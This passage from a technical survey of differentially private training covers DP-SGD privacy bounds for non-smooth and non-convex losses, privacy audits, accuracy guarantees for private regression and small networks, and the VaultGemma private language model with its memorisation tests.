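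If the parameters stay in a region of diameter D and gradients are clipped to norm C, the privacy loss has an upper bound for any training loss, smooth or not. With step size η, the two runs are at most D + 2ηC apart before the last noise addition, so that noise alone gives R = (D + 2ηC)²/(2s²), where s is the standard deviation of the noise in one update. This bound is normally very large because s is tiny compared with D. In 2023, Asoodeh and Diaz proved a sharper converging bound that requires neither convexity nor smoothness, but according to Chien and Li, it relies heavily on random batches and is no better than the simple bound above when full batches are used.

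Chien and Li improve on it by tracking how far apart a step can push two runs. For a β-smooth loss without convexity, a step multiplies their distance by at most c = 1 + ηβ, with or without clipping. Later noise can still hide an early difference, but that difference may have grown by then, so noise added j steps into the final stretch counts with weight c^(−2j). These weights add up to at most 1/(c² − 1) however long training lasts, so extra steps soon stop helping.

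Their theorem for non-smooth losses replaces smoothness with a Hölder condition on the gradient,

‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ H‖u − v‖^κ for some κ between 0 and 1.

At κ = 1 this is ordinary smoothness. A smaller κ lets the slope change infinitely fast at a point, as it does at zero for ¾|x|^(4/3), whose slope is the cube root of x. But the slope still cannot jump. At the kink of the absolute loss, the gradients on either side differ by 2 however close the two points are, while the right-hand side shrinks to zero with the distance between them. Of the six losses introduced at the start, the squared, Huber and Tukey losses were already smooth, and the absolute, quantile and hinge losses fail for every κ. The relaxation does admit losses such as |r|^1.5, which lies between absolute and squared.

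ReLU networks also fail the condition. For a single unit with prediction v·max(0, wx), the derivative with respect to w jumps from 0 to vx as the unit switches on, and applying a smooth loss to the output does not remove that jump. A network with smooth activations and a Huber or Tukey loss does satisfy the condition on a bounded region. Chien and Li estimated the constants experimentally for a small two-layer network to show that κ < 1 can give a better bound, but they do not claim that networks satisfy the condition in general.

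*Privacy of the last iterate in cyclically-traversed DP-SGD on nonconvex composite losses* (Kong and Ribero, 2025) analyzes a version of DP-SGD that is closer to practice. This version clips gradients and goes through fixed batches in a fixed order, and the loss may be non-convex. "Composite" means that the objective is the sum of the records' losses and a convex penalty. The penalty may have kinks, as in the lasso, but each record's loss must be smooth. Objective perturbation likewise allows kinks only in terms that do not depend on the data.

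One of their bounds needs no bounded region. With E passes of B batches each, and steps that multiply distances by at most A, the privacy loss is proportional to

1 + E · A^(2B)/(A² + A⁴ + … + A^(2B)).

For a convex loss without clipping, A approaches 1 and the expression becomes 1 + E/B. With clipping, the proof only brings A down to √2, and the expression is close to 1 + E/2. For E = 50 passes of B = 100 batches each, the expression is 1.5 without clipping and about 26 with it. The bound still grows with the number of passes, and allowing for clipping loses most of the benefit.

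The table shows which combinations meet the assumptions.

| Model and loss | Convex last-iterate bounds | Chien and Li | Kong and Ribero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Huber | yes | yes | yes |
| Linear, Tukey | no | yes | yes |
| Linear, absolute, quantile or hinge | no | no | no |
| Network with smooth activations, Huber or Tukey | no | on a bounded region | on a bounded region |
| ReLU network, any of these losses | no | no | no |

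### Are the ceilings low enough to use?

Meeting the assumptions helps little if training ends long before the privacy loss from composition would reach the ceiling. The example here has 10,000 records, full batches, gradients of norm at most 1, a step size of 0.1 and a region of diameter 10. Under replacement, composition over 100 steps with noise of standard deviation 20 on the sum of gradients gives R = 0.5, or ε ≈ 5.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵ by the conversion above. The next table shows what is required to guarantee the same ε for training of any length. The middle column gives the number of steps at which the privacy loss from composition would equal the ceiling. The figures for convex losses without a penalty and for non-convex losses follow from Chien and Li's theorem, which has explicit constants.

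| What the loss satisfies | Ceiling, in steps of composition | Noise needed on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth and convex, with penalty Λ = 0.01 | 4,000 | 126 |
| Smooth and convex | 2 million | 2,800 |
| Smooth with β = 1, not convex | at least 52 billion | at least 458,000 |
| Clipped gradients only | 260 billion | 1,020,000 |

The ceiling on privacy loss is useful when the model is trained with a penalty. In a Huber regression, steps after the first 4,000 then add no privacy loss, and Chien and Li's bound for strongly convex losses lowers that threshold to below 2,400. Without a penalty, few people would train a linear model long enough to benefit from the ceiling.

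The non-convex figures are unusable in practice. The sum of 10,000 clipped gradients has norm at most 10,000, so the noise in each coordinate would be at least 45 times larger than the whole signal. A smoothness constant of 1 is also optimistically low for a network. The model with two weights in sequence, which predicts ab and uses a Huber loss, already has a constant of about 25 if this region is a ball centred at zero. At that value, Chien and Li's formula gives a weaker privacy bound than the last addition of noise gives alone.

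They acknowledge that treating all the weights as a single vector makes the constants large for networks. They suggest analysing each layer separately, as Béthune and co-authors did to avoid clipping. They also propose a local version of the Hölder condition, whose constant would depend on how far apart the two runs actually are.

For now, a developer who wants a last-iterate guarantee for something like a network has to make the training problem convex. They can either train only the last layer on frozen public features or, for two classes, use the convex approximation of a two-layer ReLU network. Both options also need a smooth loss.

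### Why the impossibility result does not contradict these theorems

Annamalai constructs a loss for which the final parameter leaks as much as the whole sequence of models, at any number of steps. Chien and Li prove that privacy loss levels off as the number of steps grows, even without convexity. Both results are correct, because the gradient of Annamalai's loss jumps and Chien and Li's proof doesn't cover such losses.

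The construction recovers the running total stored in the parameter's higher digits by rounding the parameter to the nearest 10, and it treats the remainder as the latest noisy step. When the parameter moves from 4.999 to 5.001, the rounded part changes from 0 to 10 and the remainder from 4.999 to −4.999, so the gradient jumps. The gradient is therefore not Hölder continuous, which Chien and Li give as the reason the two results are compatible.

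A continuous gradient would not be enough to make the loss safe, however. If someone replaced each jump in the gradient with a very steep slope and confined the parameter to a large region, the final model would leak almost as much. The modified loss would satisfy Chien and Li's assumptions with an enormous constant, and their upper bound on the leakage would be far above the composition bound for the number of steps in question. A useful theorem for networks therefore has to limit how steeply the gradient changes, relative to the noise and the size of the region.

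### What audits of ordinary networks found

Cebere and colleagues audited three networks. They trained a convolutional network and a residual network on CIFAR-10 images, with batches of 128 and a step size of 0.01. They trained the third, which has only 68 parameters, on housing data, with batches of 400 and a step size of 0.1. Their attacker knows the starting point and the batches.

Earlier audits planted a mislabelled example and checked whether the final model had a low loss on it. That test is weak because the example's gradient may be shorter than the clipping threshold C for much of training. The attacker can avoid this problem by choosing the planted gradients directly, giving each one length C in a single coordinate, and then measuring how far that coordinate has moved since the start.

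With a planted gradient in each of 250 steps, this attack matched the composition bound on both image networks, because the other records' gradients are spread over so many coordinates that they hardly disturb any one of them. In the 68-parameter network, a randomly chosen coordinate was too noisy, but the attack came close to the bound when the attacker simulated the training beforehand and picked the coordinate that moved least.

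The researchers then kept the number of planted gradients at 250 but spread them out, one every 5 steps or one every 25. Composition gives the same ε in all three cases. The measured leak was now below that ε, and it shrank further as the gaps grew. Either the noise in the intervening steps hid the record, or the attack did not use those steps.

To find out, they designed a one-parameter problem with a planted gradient in the first step only, followed by 24 ordinary steps. The attacker also chooses the shared records' gradients to carry the difference from the first step forward. These gradients have full length and switch sign at a threshold of C/2. The absolute-loss example above uses the same mechanism with a convex loss.

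The experiments used batches of 1 to 16 records and several noise multipliers, including 1 and 8. In the runs with small batches and more noise, where hiding the intermediate models seemed to help, the measured ε fell at first and then settled at a positive value. On a convex, smooth loss, it would have kept falling towards zero.

Cebere and colleagues point out that Annamalai's construction implicitly assumes a large batch, so it doesn't cover the case where hiding the intermediate models may help. They also doubt that a real training example could both produce the planted gradients and steer the other examples' gradients in the worst possible way. If so, ordinary networks may be more private than composition bounds suggest, but nobody has yet proved a useful bound.

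### Training without gradients

Recent work extends the last-iterate analysis to zeroth-order methods, which train a model using only loss values. These methods save memory because they don't compute or store per-record gradients, and researchers have used them to fine-tune language models with more than 60 billion parameters under differential privacy. At each step, the algorithm draws a random direction u and evaluates every record's loss at w + ξu and w − ξu, for a small ξ. It divides the difference between each record's two losses by 2ξ, clips the result, averages over the records, adds noise, and moves w along u by the resulting amount.

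Composition applies to this procedure for any loss, as it does to DP-SGD, but the sharing argument does not apply because noise along u cannot hide a difference in any other direction. Adding full noise in every direction would fix this but greatly reduce accuracy.

Chien, Chen and Li (2026), in *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States*, combine noise along the chosen directions with a small amount in all directions, and prove the first bound for such methods that stops growing. It requires smooth, Lipschitz losses and a bounded region. For convex losses on a ball of radius ρ, with K directions per step and differences clipped at Δ, ε grows with the square root of

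min{T, ρn√d/(KΔ)},

leaving out constants. For non-convex losses they compute the bound numerically.

Because of the factor √d, the ceiling takes effect only after many steps. With a billion parameters, 10,000 records, ρ = 10 and Δ = 1, this takes roughly three billion steps if each step uses one direction (K = 1). With 1,000 directions, it takes about three million steps, but each step needs 1,000 times as many evaluations of the loss. Chien and colleagues also find that orthogonal directions give a better bound than independent random ones.

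The theorem excludes kinked losses, although the method may smooth a kink. For the loss |w| and u = 1, the difference (|w + ξ| − |w − ξ|)/(2ξ) equals w/ξ when |w| ≤ ξ, 1 when w > ξ, and −1 when w < −ξ. This is the slope of a Huber loss with threshold ξ, divided by ξ. In this one-parameter case, a step cannot increase the distance between two runs if the step size η is at most 2ξ. The published proof does not use this fact, and because ξ is small, the condition would require small steps.

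## Which accuracy guarantees survive

DP-SGD is private for every loss, but the model it trains can still be inaccurate. An accuracy guarantee usually bounds the excess loss, which is the gap between the loss of the released parameters and the lowest loss that any permitted parameters achieve. For convex losses, non-smoothness doesn't change the best possible bounds, but it can increase the computation needed to reach them. For neural networks, most theorems don't bound the excess loss.

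### Convex losses keep their rates

Suppose the losses are convex with Lipschitz constant 1 and the parameters lie in a region of diameter 1. Noisy gradient descent then has an expected excess training loss, averaged over the records, of order √d/(εn), up to logarithmic factors. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta prove that no (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm can do better in the worst case. With δ = 0, the best rate is d/(εn). If every loss is also strongly convex, each rate improves to its square. Smoothness improves none of these rates, because the proofs that they are optimal use linear or quadratic losses, which are smooth.

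Most users care more about the loss on new records. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates*, show that the best rate there is

1/√n + √d/(εn),

again up to logarithmic factors. The 1/√n is sampling error, which exists without privacy too. At a fixed ε, privacy therefore leaves the rate unchanged as long as there are no more parameters than records.

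Their proof shows where smoothness comes in. For parameters in a ball of radius 1 and T noisy steps of size η, the expected excess loss on new records is at most

1/(2ηT) + (η/2)(1 + 16Td ln(1/δ)/(n²ε²)) + s.

The 1/(2ηT) term shrinks as training continues, and the middle term comes from the random batches and the privacy noise. Neither depends on smoothness. The last term, s, is the most that replacing one training record can change the expected loss on a new record. It is ηT/n for a β-smooth loss with η ≤ 2/β, and 4(η√T + ηT/n) for a loss with kinks, by the SGD stability bound from the section on output perturbation.

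The table gives the sum for n = 10,000, d = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸. The excess loss is at most 2 for any parameters in the ball.

| Loss | Step size η | Steps | Gradients computed | Bound on the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, β up to 70 | 0.028 | 1,250, in batches of 141 | 176,000 | 0.04 |
| With kinks | 0.028 | 1,250, in batches of 141 | 176,000 | 4.05 |
| With kinks | 0.000001 | 100 million, one record each | 100 million | 0.10 |

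With the settings used for a smooth loss, the accuracy bound for a non-smooth loss is too large to be useful. Taking very small steps over n passes through the data lowers the bound again, but requires more than 500 times as much computation.

Bassily and colleagues avoid most of that drop in accuracy by smoothing the loss. They replace f with its Moreau envelope, the minimum over v of f(v) + (β/2)‖w − v‖². For the absolute loss in one parameter, this is the Huber loss with threshold 1/β, multiplied by β. The envelope lies below the original loss by at most 1/(2β), which is about 0.007 at β = 70, so the rate still holds. Smoothing reduces accuracy much more in objective perturbation, where it also weakens the privacy guarantee.

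Computing each gradient of the envelope requires solving a small minimisation problem. For the absolute loss in a linear model, a simple formula gives the solution, but other losses may need an inner solver. Smooth generalised linear models need the least computation, since a variant of objective perturbation reaches the optimal rate with about n log n gradient evaluations.

These guarantees don't extend to very large models. For smooth losses, the theorem has an explicit constant, and at the settings above its bound exceeds 2 once the model has more than about 217,000 parameters.

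### Private Huber regression

A rate such as √d/(εn) omits constants, which determine the size of the error when the number of features d is close to the number of records n. Dwork and colleagues calculate the error of Huber regression, including these constants, as d/n approaches a fixed value. They assume a true linear model and well-behaved random features, and measure error by the average squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients.

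For objective perturbation, the error solves a pair of equations in two unknowns. They simplify if the Huber threshold is very large and the penalty very small. Write a for d/n, s² for the variance of the label noise, and ν for the standard deviation of the random linear term. For a below 1, the error is then

a s²/(1 − a) + a²ν²/(1 − a)³.

Privacy adds 2ν² to the error at a = 0.5 and 810ν² at a = 0.9. With more features than records, the error is infinite. A real application needs a penalty, partly for this reason and partly because the privacy guarantee breaks down as the penalty approaches zero.

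Output perturbation adds the variance of its noise to the error of the non-private fit. The next table applies both sets of formulas with a Huber threshold of 1, a penalty of 1 on the summed loss, features of norm 1 and label noise of standard deviation 0.1. The true coefficients have an average square of 1, so an estimator that always returns zero has an error of 1. Both methods have R = 2 when one record is added or removed. This is a weak guarantee, equivalent to ε ≈ 11.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

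| Features per record | Objective perturbation | Output perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1.87 | 1.18 |

Objective perturbation benefits from the curvature of the data when there are few features. When there are many, the data add little curvature, and objective perturbation needs a larger ν for the same guarantee. Output perturbation is then more accurate, although at ten features per record both methods are worse than returning zero. Dwork and colleagues also find that neither method is better at every ratio of features to records, but they warn that the comparison depends heavily on which privacy bounds one uses. A tighter bound for objective perturbation would change the ratio at which output perturbation becomes better.

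Their results for noisy SGD don't fit into this comparison because they cover only a fixed number of steps as n grows, and their technical conditions exclude the standard Huber and logistic losses.

The choice of the Huber threshold k matters more when there are far more records than features. In *Adapting to Noise Tails in Private Linear Regression*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) run noisy gradient descent on the Huber loss and shrink long feature vectors to a norm of at most γ. Replacing one record then changes the average gradient by at most 2γk/n, so the privacy noise grows in proportion to k. But if the errors are skewed, a small k pulls the fit away from the true coefficients by capping large residuals.

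Suppose the errors have finite moments up to order m, where m is at least 2. The bias is then of order 1/k^(m−1) and the effect of the privacy noise is of order kd/(nμ), where μ is the privacy parameter from Gaussian differential privacy. The two balance when k is of order (nμ/d)^(1/m), which gives an error of order

(d/(nμ))^(1−1/m) + √(d/n).

The figures below give the result for n = 10,000, d = 10 and μ = 1, in units of the errors' standard deviation. They include the log n that the theorem adds to d, but leave out constants and a slowly growing factor for the number of steps.

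| Tails of the errors | Threshold k | Error from privacy and bias | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite variance only (m = 2) | 23 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Four finite moments (m = 4) | 4.8 | 0.009 | 0.044 |
| As light as a normal distribution's | 2.5 | 0.005 | 0.044 |

Privacy reduces accuracy more when the errors have heavy tails, even with a robust loss. For light tails, the rate nearly matches the known lower bound for normally distributed errors. When only s of the coefficients are non-zero, a variant that keeps just the largest noisy coefficients replaces d in the rate with roughly s log d.

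The limits on k and γ are enough to make this method private. The accuracy theorem also assumes a large enough sample and light-tailed features whose variance isn't close to zero in any direction. Unlike earlier work, Chang and colleagues don't assume a known bound on the true coefficients. In their simulations, they use a sixth of ε to find a starting point by output perturbation, and they set k from a private estimate of the labels' spread.

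### Without convexity: small gradients

On a non-convex loss, gradient descent can stop in a poor local minimum, so theorists usually settle for the much weaker guarantee that it reaches a point where the gradient is small. In the two-valley example, the loss (w² − 1)² has zero gradient at both minima, but also at w = 0, the top of the hump between them. A second-order guarantee also limits how sharply the loss curves downward at the point reached, which rules out such a hump but still allows a poor local minimum.

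For smooth non-convex losses, an older result gives a gradient norm of order (√d/(εn))^(1/2) on the training data. *Finding Differentially Private Second Order Stationary Points in Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026) improves the exponent to 2/3, even for the harder problem of minimising a loss over one set of parameters while maximising it over another. With a million parameters, a million records and ε = 1, the rates are about 0.03 and 0.01. According to *Differentially Private Bilevel Optimization* (2025), the best possible rate is unknown even for ordinary training.

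Clipping weakens the accuracy guarantee further. The federated method in *DP-FedSOFIM* (2026) is guaranteed to reach only a neighbourhood of a stationary point on smooth non-convex losses, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the privacy noise and the clipping bias.

Kinks cause a different problem, because the gradient can stay large right up to a minimum, as it does for the absolute loss. Even getting near a point with a small gradient may take a number of steps exponential in d, as Kornowski (2026) notes in *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*. Another possible target is a point where the slopes on the different sides of a kink average to zero, but *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) cites a proof that, in the worst case, no algorithm can guarantee finding one after finitely many gradient evaluations.

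Theorists therefore use a looser condition, which Goldstein introduced in 1977. A point w is (α, β)-Goldstein stationary if some weighted average of the gradients at points within distance α of w has norm at most β. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. (This β is a gradient norm, not a smoothness constant.)

For the loss |w| and α = 0.1, the point w = 0.05 satisfies the condition even with β = 0, because its neighbourhood, from −0.05 to 0.15, contains slopes of both −1 and 1, whose equal-weight average is zero. The point w = 0.5 does not satisfy it for any β below 1, because every slope nearby is 1. The condition therefore separates points near the minimum from points far from it. However, it also holds at the peak of −|w| at w = 0, where the same two slopes occur, so it does not distinguish a valley from a peak. Both shapes occur in ReLU networks.

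Kornowski proves that finding such a point without privacy takes at least on the order of 1/(αβ³) gradient evaluations in the worst case. Existing algorithms match this bound, so the worst-case rate is now known. At α = β it is 1/β⁴, the same as for smooth non-convex losses with random batches. By this measure, kinks don't slow down stochastic training, although they do weaken its guarantees.

Privacy adds a requirement on the number of records. *Private Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) gave the first such requirement, and *Improved Sample Complexity for Private Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Kornowski, Liu and Talwar, 2024) reduced it. The examples below assume a million parameters, Lipschitz constant 1, α = β = 0.1 and ε = 1, and omit constant and logarithmic factors.

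| Method | Records needed, up to constants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier result, one pass | d/(αβ³) + d^(3/2)/(εαβ²) | 1 trillion |
| Kornowski and colleagues, one pass | √d/(αβ³) + d/(εαβ²) | 1 billion |
| Kornowski and colleagues, many passes, training loss | d^(3/4)/(εα^(1/2)β^(3/2)) | 3 million |
| The same, loss on new records | the line above + d/β² | 100 million |

The improved algorithm works on a smoothed loss, the average of the original over a ball of radius α around the current parameters. This averaging makes any L-Lipschitz loss smooth, with a smoothness constant of order L√d/α. A point that is stationary for the smoothed loss at radius α is also stationary for the original at radius 2α. Smoothness matters because most of the algorithm's steps estimate only how much the gradient has changed since the previous step. For short steps on a smooth loss this change is small,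 so one record has little influence on it and the algorithm can add less noise.

Kornowski and colleagues assume that every record's loss is L-Lipschitz in all the parameters, which DP-SGD does not require. They do not clip the records' gradients, so their privacy proof uses L to set the noise. (Their "clipping parameter" limits the length of a training step.) Even the two-weight network with the absolute loss violates the Lipschitz assumption unless the weights stay in a bounded region. A developer could restore privacy by clipping each record's contribution to every gradient or gradient change. The privacy argument for DP-SGD would then apply, but the accuracy theorem would no longer cover the algorithm.

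Ge, Huang and Wu bound the excess loss for deep quantile and Huber regression, but they assume that training gets close to the global minimum.

### Networks simple enough for stronger theorems

A single ReLU unit is the smallest network for which theorists have proved stronger accuracy guarantees. Suppose the labels equal max(0, w*·x) plus noise, with unknown weights w*, and the loss is squared error. This loss is not convex in the weights, and SGD can get stuck on it. For example, if x = 1, y = 1 and the current weight is −1, the unit outputs 0 and its gradient is zero, so the record has no effect on the update.

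*Revisiting Differentially Private ReLU Regression* (Ding, Lei and colleagues, 2024) builds on GLM-tron, an older method that leaves the ReLU's derivative out of the update. The record above then contributes (0 − 1) · 1 = −1, and a step in the opposite direction raises the weight, as it should. This vector isn't the gradient of the squared loss, but DP-SGD's privacy proof doesn't require a gradient.

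Their bound on the excess loss depends on an effective dimension, which mainly counts the directions in which the features vary a lot. If the variances fall off fast enough from one direction to the next, the bound does not depend on d, even with more features than records. The theorem assumes that the ReLU model is correct and that the features are distributed symmetrically around zero, with tails similar to a normal distribution's.

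The first version, DP-GLMtron, relies on shuffling the records to strengthen privacy, so the proof works only for very small ε, of order 1/√n (about 0.01 for 10,000 records). A second version, DP-TAGLMtron, instead adds correlated noise to running sums of the updates. It allows larger ε, and its error bound is larger only by a factor of log n. In experiments on synthetic and real data, both versions outperformed DP-SGD.

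Two recent papers analyse a two-layer convolutional network on artificial data. Each input has two patches, one with a feature that identifies the class and one with random noise, and only the first layer's weights change during training. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, keep both the ReLU kinks and the clipping, a rare combination in accuracy theorems. They bound the test loss separately for each class and for common and rare features within it. The part of the upper bound due to privacy is proportional to

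1/(Λ · γ · F),

where γ is the group's share of the data and F is the strength of its feature divided by the standard deviation of the privacy noise. Λ is the clipping threshold divided by the typical size of an input.

Suppose one group makes up 90% of the data, and the other 10% has a feature half as strong. If the noise patches dominate the size of the inputs, Λ is about the same for both groups, and the privacy term is 18 times larger for the smaller group. For a fixed privacy budget, this term also grows with the square root of the number of steps, so training longer eventually makes the bound worse. The theorem applies only when each batch contains a fixed share of the dataset. Its upper and lower bounds depend on different powers of F, so they show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

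*Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion on similar data. When the feature is weak compared with the noise patches, ordinary gradient descent memorises the noise. Its training loss can become arbitrarily small while at least 11% of its predictions on new data are wrong. Gradient descent with added noise, stopped early, can learn the feature and predict well. Xu and Chen see the two results as complementary, with noise helping when the inputs have very many dimensions and hurting when they have a moderate number.

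Shi and colleagues chose the task to show that such a case exists. They also smooth the kink in the ReLU. Because they add noise to gradients without clipping them, the standard privacy proof for DP-SGD does not cover their algorithm without a separate bound on the gradients.

### Activations and losses made for DP-SGD

Few theorems cover realistic networks, so developers have mostly relied on experiments. *Tempered Sigmoid Activations for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2020) replaced the ReLU with bounded activations such as the hyperbolic tangent. ReLU outputs can keep growing during private training, and the gradients grow with them, so clipping discards increasingly more of the signal. Bounded activations reduced this problem and improved accuracy on standard image datasets, reaching 66.2% on CIFAR-10 at ε ≈ 7.5.

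In *Losing Less*, Shamsabadi and Papernot later changed the loss as well, replacing cross-entropy with a sum of three terms: squared error, a term that emphasises hard examples, and a penalty that keeps gradients small enough to reduce the clipping bias. At ε = 3, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about four percentage points.

Larger gains soon came from methods that kept the ordinary cross-entropy loss. In 2022, De and co-authors passed 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 by using a much larger network, very large batches and several altered copies of each training image. Xu and Chen credit the same work with showing that pretraining on public data can improve accuracy by 30%. In Xu and Chen's own two-layer model, the benefit of pretraining shrinks as the features of the public and private data diverge.

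## What the guarantee protects in a deployed model

The image classifiers that passed 80% accuracy in 2022 were trained at ε = 8. The protection this gives depends on how much an outsider can find out about one record at that ε.

Suppose someone studies a released model and guesses whether a particular record was in the training data. Let S be the set of models that lead to the guess "yes". By the definition of differential privacy, the chance of a correct "yes" is at most e^ε times the chance of a false alarm, plus δ. The same reasoning applied to the guess "no" gives a second limit. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, write the pair as

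e^ε α + β ≥ 1 − δ and α + e^ε β ≥ 1 − δ,

where α is the rate of false alarms and β the rate of missed records. At ε = 2 and a negligible δ, a guesser who accepts 5% false alarms can detect the record at most e² × 5%, or 37%, of the time. This holds for any method of guessing, even one that uses all the other training records and unlimited computing time.

A guesser may also start with a suspicion. Leaving δ aside, seeing the model can multiply the odds by at most e^ε.

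| ε | Highest detection rate at 5% false alarms | Highest level that a 10% suspicion can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 15% |
| 1 | 14% | 23% |
| 2 | 37% | 45% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

At ε = 8, the definition therefore rules out almost nothing. The differential-privacy blog *Ted is writing things* does the same calculation for ε = 7 and finds that a 10% suspicion can grow to more than 99%. According to the blog, values this large are fairly common in real deployments.

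These are upper limits, and a particular algorithm may do better. The earlier run of 100 full-batch steps also had ε ≈ 2, at δ = 10⁻⁵, but its full trade-off curve limits the detection rate to 12.6% at 5% false alarms, a tighter limit than ε alone would show.

No value of ε prevents inferences about a person from general patterns. In the December 2023 draft of NIST's guidelines, Near and colleagues imagine statistics showing that most people named Joe enjoy pumpkin spice lattes. Anyone who sees them can guess that a particular Joe does too, whether or not he contributed data.

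### A language model trained with differential privacy

Google's one-billion-parameter VaultGemma was the largest open-weight language model trained from the start with differential privacy when it was released in September 2025. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (*VaultGemma*, 2025) trained it with DP-SGD on the training data of an earlier Google model, Gemma 2. These data contain 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages, code and scientific articles.

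The stated guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Two datasets are neighbours if they are identical except that one has a single sequence blanked out, so that the sequence's gradient is always zero. This amounts to removing the sequence while keeping the dataset the same size.

The δ is less strict than it looks because it is slightly above 1/n, where n is the number of training sequences (thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion). A guarantee with δ at that level still permits publishing one random sequence in full. DP-SGD does not do this, and the same training run also satisfies the definition with a smaller δ and a larger ε.

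Training the model with privacy took a lot of compute. Noise matters less in a large batch, so the team shortened its sequences to 1,024 tokens to fit more of them into each step. Training ran for 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with an average of 517,989 sequences per step. In Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) advise developers to train a much smaller model, with much larger batches, than they would without privacy.

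The model is also less capable than its non-private counterparts. These scores, in per cent, compare it with Gemma 3 1B and the much older GPT-2.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
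| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues describe VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. That seems fair on average, though GPT-2 beats it on three of the six tests, and a score of 26.5% is close to guessing on four-option questions. Some of the gap to Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's older Gemma 2 recipe rather than from privacy. The largest relative drop is on TriviaQA, which is plausible for a private model because some of the facts tested probably appear in very few training sequences.

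To test for memorisation, the team took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens of each and compared its continuation with the next 50. They counted a match as exact if every token agreed, and as approximate if the continuation differed from the original text by at most 10%. VaultGemma produced no matches of either kind, while every non-private Gemma model produced some.

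### Text that appears more than once

Sinha and McKenna say that if a fact occurs in only one training sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact". This claim is stronger than the guarantee supports, since the guarantee lets probabilities change by up to a factor of 7.4, but it is consistent with the memorisation test. They add that the model can generally provide a fact that many sequences contain.

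Repeated text weakens the guarantee quickly. Each sequence removed can multiply a probability by e^ε, so the guarantee for a group of k sequences is only kε. VaultGemma's data mixture can include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three for most sources, and the privacy accounting treats each copy as a separate record. For seven copies in seven sequences, the stated guarantee becomes ε = 14, which allows a factor of about 1.2 million, and δ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵. Text can also be spread over several sequences because websites copy each other or because a single document is long.

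In 2026, Diwan, Wang and Alabi repeated Google's test on text chosen to be easier to memorise (*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*). They used 14,460 passages from the Pile, a public collection of training text. Each passage occurs there at least five times, and its first half has only one continuation in the collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of the passages exactly. Llama 3.2 1B, a non-private model of the same size, completed 10.7%, and Gemma 2 2B completed 10.9%. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma completed 9.8%.

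Google's result and this one are compatible because randomly chosen samples mostly appear once, and the guarantee is strong for them. For a passage with five copies, it weakens to ε = 10, a factor of about 22,000. Diwan and colleagues could not check whether their passages were in VaultGemma's training data, and a model can complete some text because it is predictable. But one completion was the second half of a SHA-1 hash, which is 40 random-looking characters. No model could guess 20 of those, so the hash was almost certainly in the training text.

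Diwan and colleagues also gave the model 200 prompts asking for the contact details of people with common names. In two cases the answer matched a real person's public details. They don't count this as proof of memorisation, but how the model came to produce the details may not matter much to the person concerned.

What a differential-privacy guarantee hides depends on the unit it protects. Near and colleagues illustrate this with a coffee stand that sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. If the unit is a single purchase, differential privacy hides whether the stand sold 632 or 633, but it gives no useful protection against someone trying to learn whether that customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. Similarly, protecting single taxi trips does not hide where a regular passenger lives.

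With a user-level guarantee, neighbouring datasets differ by all the data one person contributed. A developer can provide this guarantee by keeping at most k records per person and scaling the noise to k records instead of one. Near and colleagues recommend user-level privacy as the default. They warn that a contribution limit that resets every day protects only what a person does in one day, not a habit repeated over many days.

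Web text seldom reveals which passages come from the same person, so a user-level guarantee for a model like VaultGemma would be hard to define. Sinha and McKenna consider such a guarantee the better choice when the data identify their users. Phone keyboards provide such data. In federated learning, each phone computes an update from its own user's typing, and clipping that update limits the user's total contribution to it. Google trains the next-word models for its Gboard keyboard with federated learning and differential privacy, and *Ted is writing things* lists values of ε from 0.69 to 10.61, depending on the language. Even with a whole user as the unit, the guarantee at ε = 10.61 would do little to protect a record that someone already suspects was in the training data.

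### Random batches and shuffled batches

VaultGemma's ε of 2 depends heavily on choosing the training batches at random and keeping them secret. Training processed about 52 billion sequences in 100,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the data. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.614 times the clipping threshold. If an observer knew which four batches contained a given sequence, the Gaussian formula would give μ = √4/0.614 ≈ 3.3, and ε would be about 25 at the stated δ instead of 2.

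The calculation requires Poisson sampling, in which DP-SGD draws examples independently at random. Most training code instead shuffles the data and splits it into equal batches, because that is faster and suits the hardware. Many developers, including Abadi and co-authors, have then quoted the ε for Poisson sampling without accounting for the difference.

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, found that the privacy gap between DP-SGD with shuffled batches and DP-SGD with Poisson subsampling can be very large. Their setting was one pass over the data in 10,000 steps, with δ = 10⁻⁶.

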